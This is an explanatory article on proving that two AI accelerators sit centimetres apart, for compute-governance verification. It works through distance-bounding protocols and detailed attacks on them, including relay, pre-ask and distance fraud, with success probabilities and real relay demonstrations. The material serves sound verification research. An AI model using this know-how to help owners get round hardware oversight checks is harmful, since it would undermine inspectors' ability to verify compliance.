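# Relay, distance fraud and collusion attacks on timing proofs that two AI chips are close together

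## What would a proximity proof between two chips establish, and who would want one?

A proximity proof is evidence that two identified devices are within a stated distance of each other. The usual method is distance bounding, in which one device sends another a challenge, times the reply, and calculates the farthest away the other could be, given that no signal travels faster than light. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced distance bounding in the early 1990s as a defence against relay attacks, in which a third party passes messages between two honest devices that are far apart. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists contactless payment cards, wireless car keys and radio-tag access controls among the systems open to such attacks. Two AI chips, such as data-centre GPUs, could in principle run the same kind of test.

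Suppose a company has accepted a rule on how it may wire its accelerators together. It tells a foreign inspectorate that two accelerators, each with a known identity, sit a few centimetres apart on one board and share a short direct link. The inspectorate wants evidence of this but would prefer not to send anyone to check.

The inspectorate is the remote verifier, the outside party that must be convinced and has no physical access to the hardware. One accelerator, the measuring chip, sends the challenge and runs the clock, and the other, the answering chip, replies. Most of the literature calls the measuring chip the verifier and the answering chip the prover, which is confusing when the party that wants the proof is a thousand kilometres away. The company is the owner, the party with physical control of the chips, the board, the power and the clocks.

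In a shop, the payment terminal times the card and the shopkeeper trusts the terminal. The inspectorate has no such terminal, and it can't time the chips from its own office because delays on ordinary networks vary far too much. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated a private 5G link tuned for low delay, and the round-trip times of honest replies still spread over 2.60 milliseconds. Light needs less than a nanosecond to travel ten centimetres and back. So the measuring chip, which has been in the owner's building all along, has to do the timing on the spot and send out a signed result.

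Owners sometimes make elaborate efforts to deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

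### What a signature leaves out

An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and state, signed with a key kept inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a security module on the chip generates a pair of keys and the verifier receives the public one in advance. The chip later collects measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs them with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the signature also covers a fresh random number from the verifier, the reply cannot be a recording. The signed bits are the same however far they travel, so the verifier learns which chip replied but nothing about where it was.

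Even identifying the chip depends on its private key staying on it. An owner who extracts the key can load it onto another chip and have that chip answer from somewhere else, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract such keys. They propose identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences instead, and re-identified 24 Nvidia H200s with up to 100% accuracy. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a timing variation of one part in a million is 2.9 microseconds, which corresponds to more than 400 metres of distance. Such a fingerprint may help identify the chip, but it could not itself be the timed reply in a test at the scale of a circuit board.

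### From time to distance

Call the round-trip time T, the processing delay (the part of T spent inside the chips) p, and the speed of light c. Whatever remains after subtracting p went on travel, out and back, so the distance d obeys

d ≤ c × (T − p) / 2

Protocols use the same inequality to decide whether a response passes. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* gives the threshold as 2d/c, where d is the largest distance allowed, plus the time the answering device needs to process a challenge and respond. For a limit of 10 centimetres, 2d/c is two thirds of a nanosecond. *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025) applies the same limit to every round of its protocol, using an estimate of the answering party's computing time.

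The test's accuracy depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose the verifier allows 100 nanoseconds for processing and the owner finds a way to make the chip answer in 90. The 10 nanoseconds saved are slack, meaning time that the test allows but physics does not require. An attacker can use them to add 1.5 metres of distance, fifteen times the limit that the test was meant to enforce.

| Unexplained round-trip time | Distance at the speed of light | Distance through optical fibre |
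|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | about 10 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | about 100 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | about 100 km |

Light travels through fibre at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so Rajaraman and colleagues count 100 kilometres of hidden relay for each millisecond of slack, rather than the 150 that the vacuum speed would allow. A cautious verifier uses the middle column, because a radio relay can send signals through air at almost the vacuum speed.

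Communication within a chip package takes much longer than light would need to cover the same distance. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed memory requests inside Nvidia's B200, which has two silicon dies in a single package. Requests that crossed from one die to the other took 30 clock cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds, longer than those that did not. Treating that delay as a round trip at the speed of light would put the dies 2.3 metres apart, even though they share a package.

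### Rules that depend on how chips are connected

Demand for such a proof would come from proposed limits on clusters. Training a frontier model takes many accelerators with very fast links between them, so several proposals would regulate those links. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the "fixed set", a manufacturer or regulator authorises a particular group of chips, called a pod, to exchange data at high speed, while traffic to anything outside the pod stays slow. The "adjustable cap" has no predefined pod. Instead, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it talks to and communicates with no more than a permitted number of them, a limit that only an authorised body can change.

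Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews a proposal to hold communication outside a pod below 1 gigabyte per second, while the direct links on an Nvidia H100 carry 900 gigabytes per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods as small as four chips, with a bandwidth limit intended to make large training runs prohibitively slow, for example a hundred times slower than on fully networked GPUs. It suggests that a treaty body check compliance through random physical inspections, security cameras, and monitoring of the cable supply chain, in case someone has modified the slow cables to run fast.

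Remote evidence could replace some of those visits. O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of a fixed pod's integrity as an open question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", an auditable second chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. The proposed uses include verifying a configuration and limiting cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users.

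The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), gives a protocol for this. A workload starts with a declared map of which device may send data to which. Each guarantee processor asks an outside governance system to approve its list of recipients, and receives their public keys with the approval. It then generates a random session key, encrypts it for those recipients and sends it to them. A chip that is not on the list may intercept the traffic but cannot read it.

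This controls which chips can communicate without measuring the distance between them, and it would work even if half the cluster were in another city. That may be all a regulator needs to enforce a cap on the number of chips. Distance matters when the claim is about physical layout, for example that a declared pod is one compact unit on one board, or that a guarantee processor sits beside the accelerator it is supposed to monitor. A proximity proof seems more useful in the second case. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate a guarantee processor from its accelerator if the processor was added after manufacture. As a defence, they suggest an enclosure that can also be added later. A short-range timing test might give the inspectorate another way to check that the two are still together.

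A proximity proof would still leave most of a cluster rule unchecked. It only sets an upper limit on the distance between two chips. It cannot show that two chips are far apart, or that neither has other connections. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack it would not detect. The owner splits a training job between supposedly separate clusters, compromises a few devices, and uses them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients (the numerical updates that training produces) from one cluster to the other. Every pair of chips within each cluster could pass a distance test while this went on.

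Limits on links may also stop being worth enforcing at some point. Ansari rates chip-level restrictions as speculative, the lowest of four grades of feasibility, and notes that start-ups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Location checks at the scale of countries

The timing tests that governments and chip makers are discussing are much coarser than a proximity proof, since they check only which country a chip is in. In delay-based location verification, a landmark server at a known place sends a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Using several landmarks narrows down the region. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also describe the obvious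 evasions, in which an owner lengthens the delay by routing traffic along a detour or shortens it with private fibre.

Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia's existing fleet-management software is opt-in, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the operator who installs the reporting agent can also disable or remove it.

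In the United States, the main bill is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan measure against chip smuggling that had not become law by early December 2026. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. On Rehman's (2026) lay reading in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, this would not necessarily be a timing test, because location pings are one of about four options Commerce could choose from, and on-site audits are another.

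By November the bill was one of three chip-security measures being considered for the Senate's annual defence act. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "potentially infeasible". On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The notice doesn't name the bills, so it is weak evidence that he backed this one.

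There appears to be no published proof, at centimetre scale, that two accelerators are close together. The work of Alpay and Alpay is perhaps the closest, because it combines nanosecond measurements inside a GPU with a location check. But it concerns one GPU at a time, and its best location result placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre. Reaching ten centimetres, the scale of a circuit board, would require precision more than 400,000 times finer.

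The change of scale also changes who controls the clock. Alpay and Alpay observe that a dishonest host can delay a reply but cannot send a signal faster than light, so a quick reply to a trusted landmark is good evidence that the host is nearby. The landmark can be trusted because the hardware's owner does not run it. When both chips are on the owner's board, the owner may have tampered with the clock too.

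### Who lies in each attack

O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of hostile settings that runs from attackers who spend little, through attackers who spend a lot but fear being caught, to attackers who do not care whether anyone notices. The owner in the inspectorate's case is most likely in the middle, because a company caught faking the test would be worse off than one that had refused to take it. Such an owner can choose among five kinds of fraud, four of which are standard in the distance-bounding literature. In the table, an honest chip follows the protocol as designed, and a dishonest chip is one whose behaviour or keys the owner has subverted.

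| Attack | Honest | Dishonest | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay attack (mafia fraud) | Both chips | A third party between them | The third party passes messages between two chips that are far apart |
| Distance fraud | The measuring chip | The answering chip, acting alone | The answering chip makes itself seem nearer than it is |
| Distance hijacking | The measuring chip and another chip near it | A distant answering chip | The distant chip takes credit for the nearby chip's replies |
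| Terrorist fraud | The measuring chip | A distant answering chip and a nearby accomplice | The distant chip helps the accomplice to pass without giving up its long-term key |
| Collusive relaying | The answering chip, in the simplest case | The measuring chip and whoever runs the relay | The party that measures the time is in on the relay |

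## How does a timed reply become a limit on distance?

In the most obvious timing test, the measuring chip sends a random number and times how long the answering chip takes to sign and return it. Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt proposed timing an authentication exchange in this general way around 1990. The test doesn't work at short range, because signing takes far longer than the signal's journey and the signing time varies.

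Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, in *Security of Distance-Bounding*, give the example of a smart card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a reply, with a variation of 0.1%. That variation is 0.1 milliseconds, or 15 kilometres by the formula. (The survey prints 30,000 kilometres, apparently because of an error in the units.) An accelerator's security module would be faster, but probably not fast enough. If it signed in 100 microseconds, keeping the error below ten centimetres would require knowing the signing time to within seven parts in a million. Hancke (2009) also points out, in *Security of proximity identification systems*, that a dishonest device with faster hardware could sign early and use the time saved to appear closer than it is.

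Timing a round trip requires an accurate clock only on the measuring chip. The answering chip could instead record when the challenge arrived and sign that time afterwards, which would exclude the time spent signing from the measurement. But the two chips would then need precisely synchronised clocks, and the measuring chip would have to rely on the answering chip's report, which a distant chip could falsify by giving an earlier time.

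Distance-bounding protocols do the slow cryptography before or after the timed phase. During the timed phase, the two chips exchange single bits, and the answering chip does as little work as possible on each one. Its reply still has to depend on both the challenge and a secret. If the answering chip merely echoed each challenge, an attacker's device beside the measuring chip could do the same. If it sent secret bits agreed in advance, it could send them before the challenge arrived and so appear nearer than it was.

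### Brands and Chaum's commitment

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, combined the two with the XOR operation, which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Their protocol has a setup stage, a timed phase of n rounds and a final check:

1. The answering chip picks n random secret bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the measuring chip a commitment to them. This can be a cryptographic hash of the bits, which fixes their values without revealing them.
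2. In round i, the measuring chip sends a random challenge bit cᵢ and starts its clock. The answering chip immediately replies with rᵢ = cᵢ XOR mᵢ.
3. After the last round, the answering chip reveals its secret bits and signs a transcript of all the challenges it received and all the replies it sent.
4. The measuring chip checks the signature, the commitment, the value of every reply and the time that each reply took.

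Without the commitment, a dishonest answering chip could send a random reply early from far away, wait for the challenge, and then claim whichever secret bit made the reply consistent with the challenge.

The signature guards against a relay attack by a man in the middle, who has one device beside each chip. The answering chip is too far away to reply in time, so the attacker's device beside the measuring chip has to reply for it. He can guess the reply, which is right half the time, and forward the real challenge so that the answering chip later signs an accurate transcript. Or he can send the answering chip a guessed challenge before the real one exists. That challenge and its reply reveal the secret bit, so he can then answer the measuring chip correctly. But the answering chip signs the challenge it received, so if the guess was wrong, the transcript won't match and the measuring chip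 will reject the run. Either way, he gets through each round with probability 1/2, and all n rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

### Hancke and Kuhn's two tables

Radio tags in the early 2000s had trouble with this design because they drew their power from the reader, computed slowly, and had to send the final transcript over a slow link. In *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, Hancke and Kuhn (2005) removed the commitment and the signature. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* still calls their protocol one of the canonical designs.

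The two chips start with a shared secret key K. The measuring chip sends a nonce, a value it will never reuse for the same purpose. In the version that suits accelerators, the answering chip sends one too. Each chip feeds the key and both nonces into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and splits the 2n output bits into two n-bit tables, table 0 and table 1. This setup can take any amount of time because the clock has not started.

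In each timed round, the challenge bit selects a table. The answering chip replies with the next bit from that table and destroys the corresponding bit in the other. The measuring chip has the same tables, so it can check the replies without any further message. It doesn't need a commitment either, because the key and the nonces already fix both possible replies.

Hancke and Kuhn give an example with eight rounds. Table 0 contains 10011011, table 1 contains 01110110, and the measuring chip's challenges are 01001100.

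| Round | Table 0 | Table 1 | Challenge | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The replies are 11010111. An eavesdropper who recorded them would learn half the bits in the tables, but the next run uses new nonces, which produce new tables.

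The second nonce prevents an attack that Hancke and Kuhn describe. If only the measuring chip supplied a nonce, an attacker could forward it to the answering chip twice, send opposite challenges on the two runs, and so collect both tables in full. The original design could omit the second nonce if the tag could detect being run at twice its normal speed, because the attacker would then not have time for both runs. A tag's tuned antenna gives it a crude check of this kind, but an accelerator takes its clock from a board that the owner controls, so a second nonce is the safer choice.

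### Questioning the answering chip early

Dropping the signature lets a man in the middle use answers he collected in advance. He first forwards the nonces so that both chips compute the same tables. Then, before the measuring chip begins the timed phase, he runs that phase himself with the distant answering chip, using guessed challenges. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014) calls this the pre-ask strategy. He learns one bit from each row of the tables and has time to send those bits to his device beside the measuring chip.

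When a real challenge arrives, it matches his guess half the time, and he already has the correct reply. Otherwise the answering chip has destroyed the bit he needs. The bit he obtained tells him nothing about it, so he has to guess, and he is right half the time. His chance in each round is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

Suppose he attacks the eight rounds above with the early challenges 00011001.

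| Round | Early challenge | Bit obtained | Real challenge | Bit he sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (known) | right |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (guess) | right |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (known) | right |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (guess) | right |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (known) | right |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (guess) | wrong |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (known) | right |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (guess) | wrong |

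He gets six rounds right out of eight, which is the average for this attack, and the measuring chip rejects him. He would pass all eight rounds in about 10% of attempts, compared with 0.4% under Brands and Chaum's protocol.

### How many rounds are enough?

Cryptographers often aim for a chance of success so small that repeated attempts are hopeless. Take 2⁻⁶⁴, about one in 18 billion billion. Brands and Chaum's protocol reaches it in 64 rounds. For Hancke and Kuhn's, the number of rounds must satisfy (3/4)ⁿ ≤ 2⁻⁶⁴, so

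n ≥ 64 / log₂(4/3) ≈ 154.2

which means 155 rounds. If a designer kept to 64 rounds, the attacker's chance would be (3/4)⁶⁴, or about 2⁻²⁶·⁶, roughly one in 100 million.

A one-in-100-million chance of a successful attack may be acceptable in a shop, where a cashier would notice a customer whose card kept failing. But an owner with both chips in its own building can let a machine retry all night. At a thousand attempts a second, the attack would take a little over a day on average to succeed, compared with more than 500 million years if the chance were 2⁻⁶⁴. The measuring chip could also count failed runs and include the count in its signed result, but extra rounds take little time. Going from 64 to 155 rounds adds about nine microseconds, assuming 100 nanoseconds per round.

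These calculations hold only if nobody finds a better attack. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) reports that Abidin, who designed a distance-bounding protocol that uses quantum signals, estimated a man in the middle's chance of success at 3/4 per round, and that Verschoor later found an attack that succeeds with probability 7/8. Against an attacker who plays each round separately, the protocol would then need 333 rounds, rather than 155, to reduce his overall chance of success to 2⁻⁶⁴.

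Several later designs try to make early questions less useful while keeping the tag simple. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues make each reply depend on the earlier challenges as well as the current one, so a wrong guess in one round can spoil the bits that the attacker collects afterwards. Noise in one round can also spoil later rounds for an honest chip, so their protocol needs a way to detect where that has happened. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) describes another such design, which stores its replies in a branching tree. It resists early questions better, but its full form needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

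Accelerators have a simpler remedy, because they have enough computing power to produce a signature. The answering chip could use Hancke and Kuhn's tables and then sign the challenges it received, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol. If an attacker queried the chip early with a wrongly guessed challenge, the wrong guess would appear in the signed transcript, so the attacker's chance of success would fall back to 1/2 per round.

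### Allowing for wrong bits

In the test as described so far, a single wrong reply means failure. Ordinary links use error correction, but it would add delay, so the timed bits travel without it and noise will flip some of them. A practical rule is therefore to accept the answering chip if at least k of its n replies are correct.

This helps the attacker as well, since he can pass off some of his wrong guesses as noise. Against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, his chance becomes the sum of his chances of getting exactly k replies right, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

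P(attacker passes) = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × (3/4)ⁱ × (1/4)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n rounds he gets right. For Brands and Chaum's protocol, 1/2 replaces both 3/4 and 1/4. Their protocol also needs a change, because one flipped bit would make the two sides' transcripts differ and the signature check fail. The answering chip has to send its record of the challenges and replies, along with the signature, over a reliable link, and the measuring chip then counts the differences between the two records.

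Hancke calculates the attacker's chances for 63 rounds. The second column in the table below adds the chance that a strict test rejects an honest chip. It comes from a similar sum and assumes that noise corrupts 5% of the honest chip's replies.

| Wrong replies allowed | Honest runs rejected | Attacker passes, Hancke-Kuhn | Attacker passes, Brands-Chaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
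| 3 | 39% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.005 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With seven errors allowed, an honest chip nearly always passes, but an attacker on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol succeeds about once in 200 attempts. That is more than 380,000 times as often as with no errors allowed.

More rounds can fix this, because an honest chip gets about 95% of its replies right and the attacker only 75%, so a longer test makes them easier to tell apart. Hancke estimates that 440 rounds would reduce the chance of rejecting an honest chip and the chance of accepting an attacker to about one in ten billion each. Brands and Chaum's protocol would need 125 rounds. On contactless cards, the 440-round protocol still finishes sooner, in 0.44 milliseconds against about 2.5 on the fastest standard he considers, because Brands and Chaum's protocol has to send its transcript over the card's slow data link.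 Most of that time advantage would disappear on accelerators, which have very fast data links.

There should also be much less noise between two chips on one board than between a card and a reader. If the measuring chip allowed one wrong bit in 155, the attacker's chance under Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would rise from about 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻⁵⁸·⁶. Fourteen more rounds would bring the chance back below 2⁻⁶⁴.

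### What two accelerators would need

To run Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the two accelerators would first need a shared session key. Hancke and Kuhn note that public-key methods can set one up before the test starts, and accelerators that can sign attestations already have some of what this requires. The chips would have to authenticate each other while agreeing on the key, or a man in the middle could agree on a separate key with each chip and answer every challenge himself. Both chips would also contribute nonces, which must be unique but need not be secret.

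The harder requirement is a dedicated path for the timed bits. Links between accelerators carry data in packets, with headers and error checks, and a dishonest chip can exploit the time these take. Hancke and Kuhn's reply needs only a lookup in a two-bit memory, which a few logic gates can perform without waiting for the next clock tick. Two accelerators would need a circuit like that at each end of a short wire, separate from the logic that handles ordinary traffic. *Attacks on Time-of-Flight Distance Bounding Channels* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2008) mentions that engineers have built something similar for payment cards with metal contacts. Adding such a circuit to an accelerator would probably mean changing the chip's design.

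For each chip to have its own evidence that the other is near, each must time the other. They could run the test twice, swapping roles, but in 2003 Srdjan Čapkun, Levente Buttyán and Jean-Pierre Hubaux published a more compact method based on Brands and Chaum's protocol. Both chips first commit to secret bits. Chip A sends its first secret bit, and chip B replies with that bit XORed with its own. Chip A then XORs B's reply with its next secret bit and sends the result straight back. Every bit after the first answers the previous bit and challenges the other chip to reply, so each chip can time the other throughout. At the end, both reveal their secret bits and authenticate the exchange.

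A single flipped bit makes this protocol fail, so Dave Singelée and Bart Preneel proposed in 2007 that the chips add an error-correcting code, in which extra bits computed from the secret ones allow the receiver to repair mistakes. Hancke found that a man in the middle can exploit this. With a code that turns 28 secret bits into 63 and can repair seven errors, the attacker guesses the first 28 replies while forwarding the challenges to the real chip. The chip's replies arrive too late to use in those rounds, but they reveal its secret bits. From these he can calculate the 35 extra bits and answer the remaining rounds correctly. The receiver then repairs up to seven of his wrong guesses as if they were noise. His probability of success is about 0.006, against 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ when the measuring chip only counts errors in Brands and Chaum's protocol.

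Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol does not prove proximity to anyone who distrusts the measuring device. The measuring chip knows both tables, so it could write out a perfect set of challenges and replies without contacting the answering chip. A signature from the answering chip would show that it took part, but not how long its replies took, so a remote verifier would still depend on a time that the measuring chip recorded and signed.

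## How far apart can two honest chips be if someone relays their messages?

In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described how a little girl could play two chess grandmasters by post without losing to both. She plays white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so she either wins one game or draws both. In 1987 Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio showed that the same trick works against a challenge-response payment protocol, and called the attack mafia fraud.

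Most of the literature treats "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" as synonyms, but Avoine and colleagues note that some researchers reserve "relay attack" for an attacker who forwards messages without changing them. Unlike an attacker who questions the answering chip early, this one doesn't have to guess any bits, because the distant chip supplies the right reply every time, and the delay is the only sign of the attack.

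Encryption and signatures don't prevent relaying, because an attacker can forward a message without reading it and a signature stays valid wherever he sends it. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (2025) describes such an attack on electric cars that pay for their own charging. The car signs a random challenge from the charging station, but the signature doesn't cover which station the car is connected to. An attacker can forward the challenge from a genuine station to a fake one where the victim has plugged in, and the victim's car then authorises a payment at the genuine station. The paper proposes including the station's identity in what the car signs, so that a signature obtained at the fake station is useless at the genuine one.

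Two accelerators could also sign each other's identities, but that would not prove they were close. In the charging fraud, the car is connected to the wrong station, whereas when an owner relays messages between two accelerators, each is communicating with the right chip and only the claimed distance is false.

### A relayed card payment

Designers of payment systems long thought relays were too difficult and expensive to worry about. Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, built one against Chip & PIN, the UK's card payment system. In their scenario, Alice pays $20 for lunch by putting her card into a terminal that a crooked waiter, Bob, has rebuilt. At the same moment his accomplice, Carol, is at a jeweller's, buying a $2,000 diamond ring with a fake card wired to a laptop in her backpack. Two laptops relay challenges from the jeweller's terminal to Alice's card and send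 back its replies. Alice types in her PIN, which Bob's equipment passes to Carol. The bank receives valid data from a genuine card and confirmation that the PIN was correct, so it charges Alice for the ring.

For their relay, Drimer and Murdoch bought a terminal on eBay for $50 and replaced its circuitry. The other parts they list prices for cost less than $400 in total, not counting the laptops. They tested the relay on a working terminal in a shop, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the payment went through.

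In a separate test with a handheld card reader of the kind banks issue for online banking, the relay still worked reliably after three seconds of delay was added. In that time, a signal at the speed of light could travel to a real card 450,000 kilometres away, farther than the Moon, and back.

The UK payments association said at the time that it knew of no real fraud of this kind. Drimer and Murdoch thought criminals had easier methods. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on card payments, reports that researchers have since demonstrated relays on contactless cards as well.

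### Borrowing another computer's security chip

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records a hash of each piece of software the machine loads as it starts. On request, the TPM signs these records, and the signed statement is called a quote. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a "cuckoo attack" in which malware on the user's computer intercepts requests meant for the local TPM and forwards them to another machine, which the attacker has started with approved software. The second machine's TPM signs an accurate record of that software, and the user wrongly concludes that the infected computer is clean.

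In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried to use timing to detect a version of this attack. In their scenario, an attacker replaces a public kiosk, such as a voting terminal, with an impostor and keeps the real kiosk connected elsewhere. The user's smart card asks the TPM for a series of quotes and compares the total time with earlier measurements from an honest machine.

In their experiments, a run of 200 requests to the TPM took about 149 seconds. From the noise they measured, they calculated that an extra 0.82 milliseconds over the whole run would be suspicious. The impostor would have to forward about 1.5 megabytes during the run, so it would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to stay under that limit. They argued that such a fast link would require a cable, which anyone inspecting the kiosk could see.

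That speed is no longer demanding, since the direct links on an Nvidia H100 are almost 500 times as fast. If the link were fast enough to make the transmission time negligible, the attacker could use the whole 0.82 milliseconds for the signal's travel time. Over 200 exchanges, that is about 4 microseconds each, enough for a signal to travel 600 metres and back at the speed of light.

Even that limit depended on favourable conditions. Fink and colleagues shut down many background services, then timed the TPM and the smart card separately without testing the complete path. The TPM runs also fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, probably because of how the operating system schedules work. They calculated the limit from the largest cluster, so an honest machine whose run landed in the next one would fail, and they acknowledge that false alarms are likely. In *SYNERGÍA*, Ozga, Faqeh and colleagues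 (2022) consider such stable conditions impractical in a real data centre.

Some newer defences replace timing with keys tied to a particular machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs each derive a key from the machine they run on. If an attacker relays a request to a different machine, the keys don't match and decryption fails. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a protected program's attestation to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It assumes that the provider won't tamper with its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

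Neither defence would help the inspectorate much. Two accelerators are separate chips, so a key derived from one can't show where the other is. And the company that runs the data centre is the party under suspicion.

### A timing test that worked

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) had more success with timing. It aims to protect SGX, a feature of Intel processors that runs a program in an "enclave" shielded even from the operating system. SGX attestation shows that an enclave contains the expected code and runs on a genuine processor, but not which computer the processor is in. An attacker who controls the intended computer's operating system can therefore relay the attestation to his own machine. There he can measure the processor's power use to extract secrets, or wait until someone discovers a new weakness.

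The fullest account of the system is by Puddu (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, his doctoral thesis. He argues that giving every processor a public identity would not prevent the relay, because manufacturers certify processors long before anyone knows who will own them. ProximiTEE instead relies on a small trusted device that plugs into the computer's USB port and whose public key the remote verifier already has. The test works as follows:

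1. The verifier opens an encrypted connection to the device and tells it which enclave to check.
2. The device checks the enclave's ordinary attestation, learns its public key and opens a second encrypted connection to it.
3. The device sends the enclave a random number r and starts its clock. The enclave replies with r + 1.
4. The device repeats this for 50 rounds. It accepts the enclave if at least 30% of the replies, or 15, are correct and arrive within 186 microseconds.
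5. The device tells the verifier that the test has succeeded, and the verifier starts sending messages to the enclave through it.

Parno had ruled out distance bounding for TPMs because of their slow signatures, but an SGX enclave can run a protocol that keeps signing out of the timed phase. (The device also repeats the timing afterwards, to check that nobody has unplugged it.)

To simulate a relay, the researchers connected the computer to a second one through a one-metre Ethernet cable. They gave the attacker several advantages. The second computer had its replies ready in advance, so it spent no time computing them. Keeping the network queues full cut the average round trip, as measured by the standard ping tool, from about 380 microseconds to 153. The researchers then halved the network delays they had measured, to represent an attacker with an infinitely fast network card at his end.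 Over 20 million rounds, honest and relayed replies took clearly different times:

| Where the enclave was | Average reply time | Range containing 95% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| On the computer with the USB device | 185 microseconds | 150 to 200 microseconds |
| On the other computer, through the relay | 264 microseconds | 209 to 650 microseconds |

The 186-microsecond limit is just above the honest average, so many honest replies miss it. But an honest enclave needs only 15 of its 50 replies to meet the limit, and it passes with probability 0.999999977. The simulated attacker passes with probability 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴. If the rounds are independent, these figures imply that about two thirds of honest replies meet the limit, compared with roughly one in 1,100 relayed replies.

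The attacker's tiny chance of success applies only to relays about as slow as this one. On average, the relay added about 80 microseconds, nearly all of it inside the computers and their network cards. A signal needs only about 10 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of cable and back. The test sets only a loose limit on distance. Few honest replies took less than about 145 microseconds, which is 41 microseconds below the time limit. An attacker who could match those quick replies and relay at the speed of light could pass the test with the chips about 6 kilometres apart.

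Puddu concedes that the prototype can't prevent every relay to another server in the same rack. InfiniBand, a fast type of network used in some data centres, can have latencies as low as 7 microseconds. The enclave takes 6 to 10 microseconds to compute a reply, and the round trip over USB varies by another 10 to 20, so a relay that added only 7 microseconds would be hard to tell from normal variation. He suggests using more rounds and a faster device, such as a programmable chip on the computer's internal PCIe bus, where latencies can be as low as 1 microsecond.

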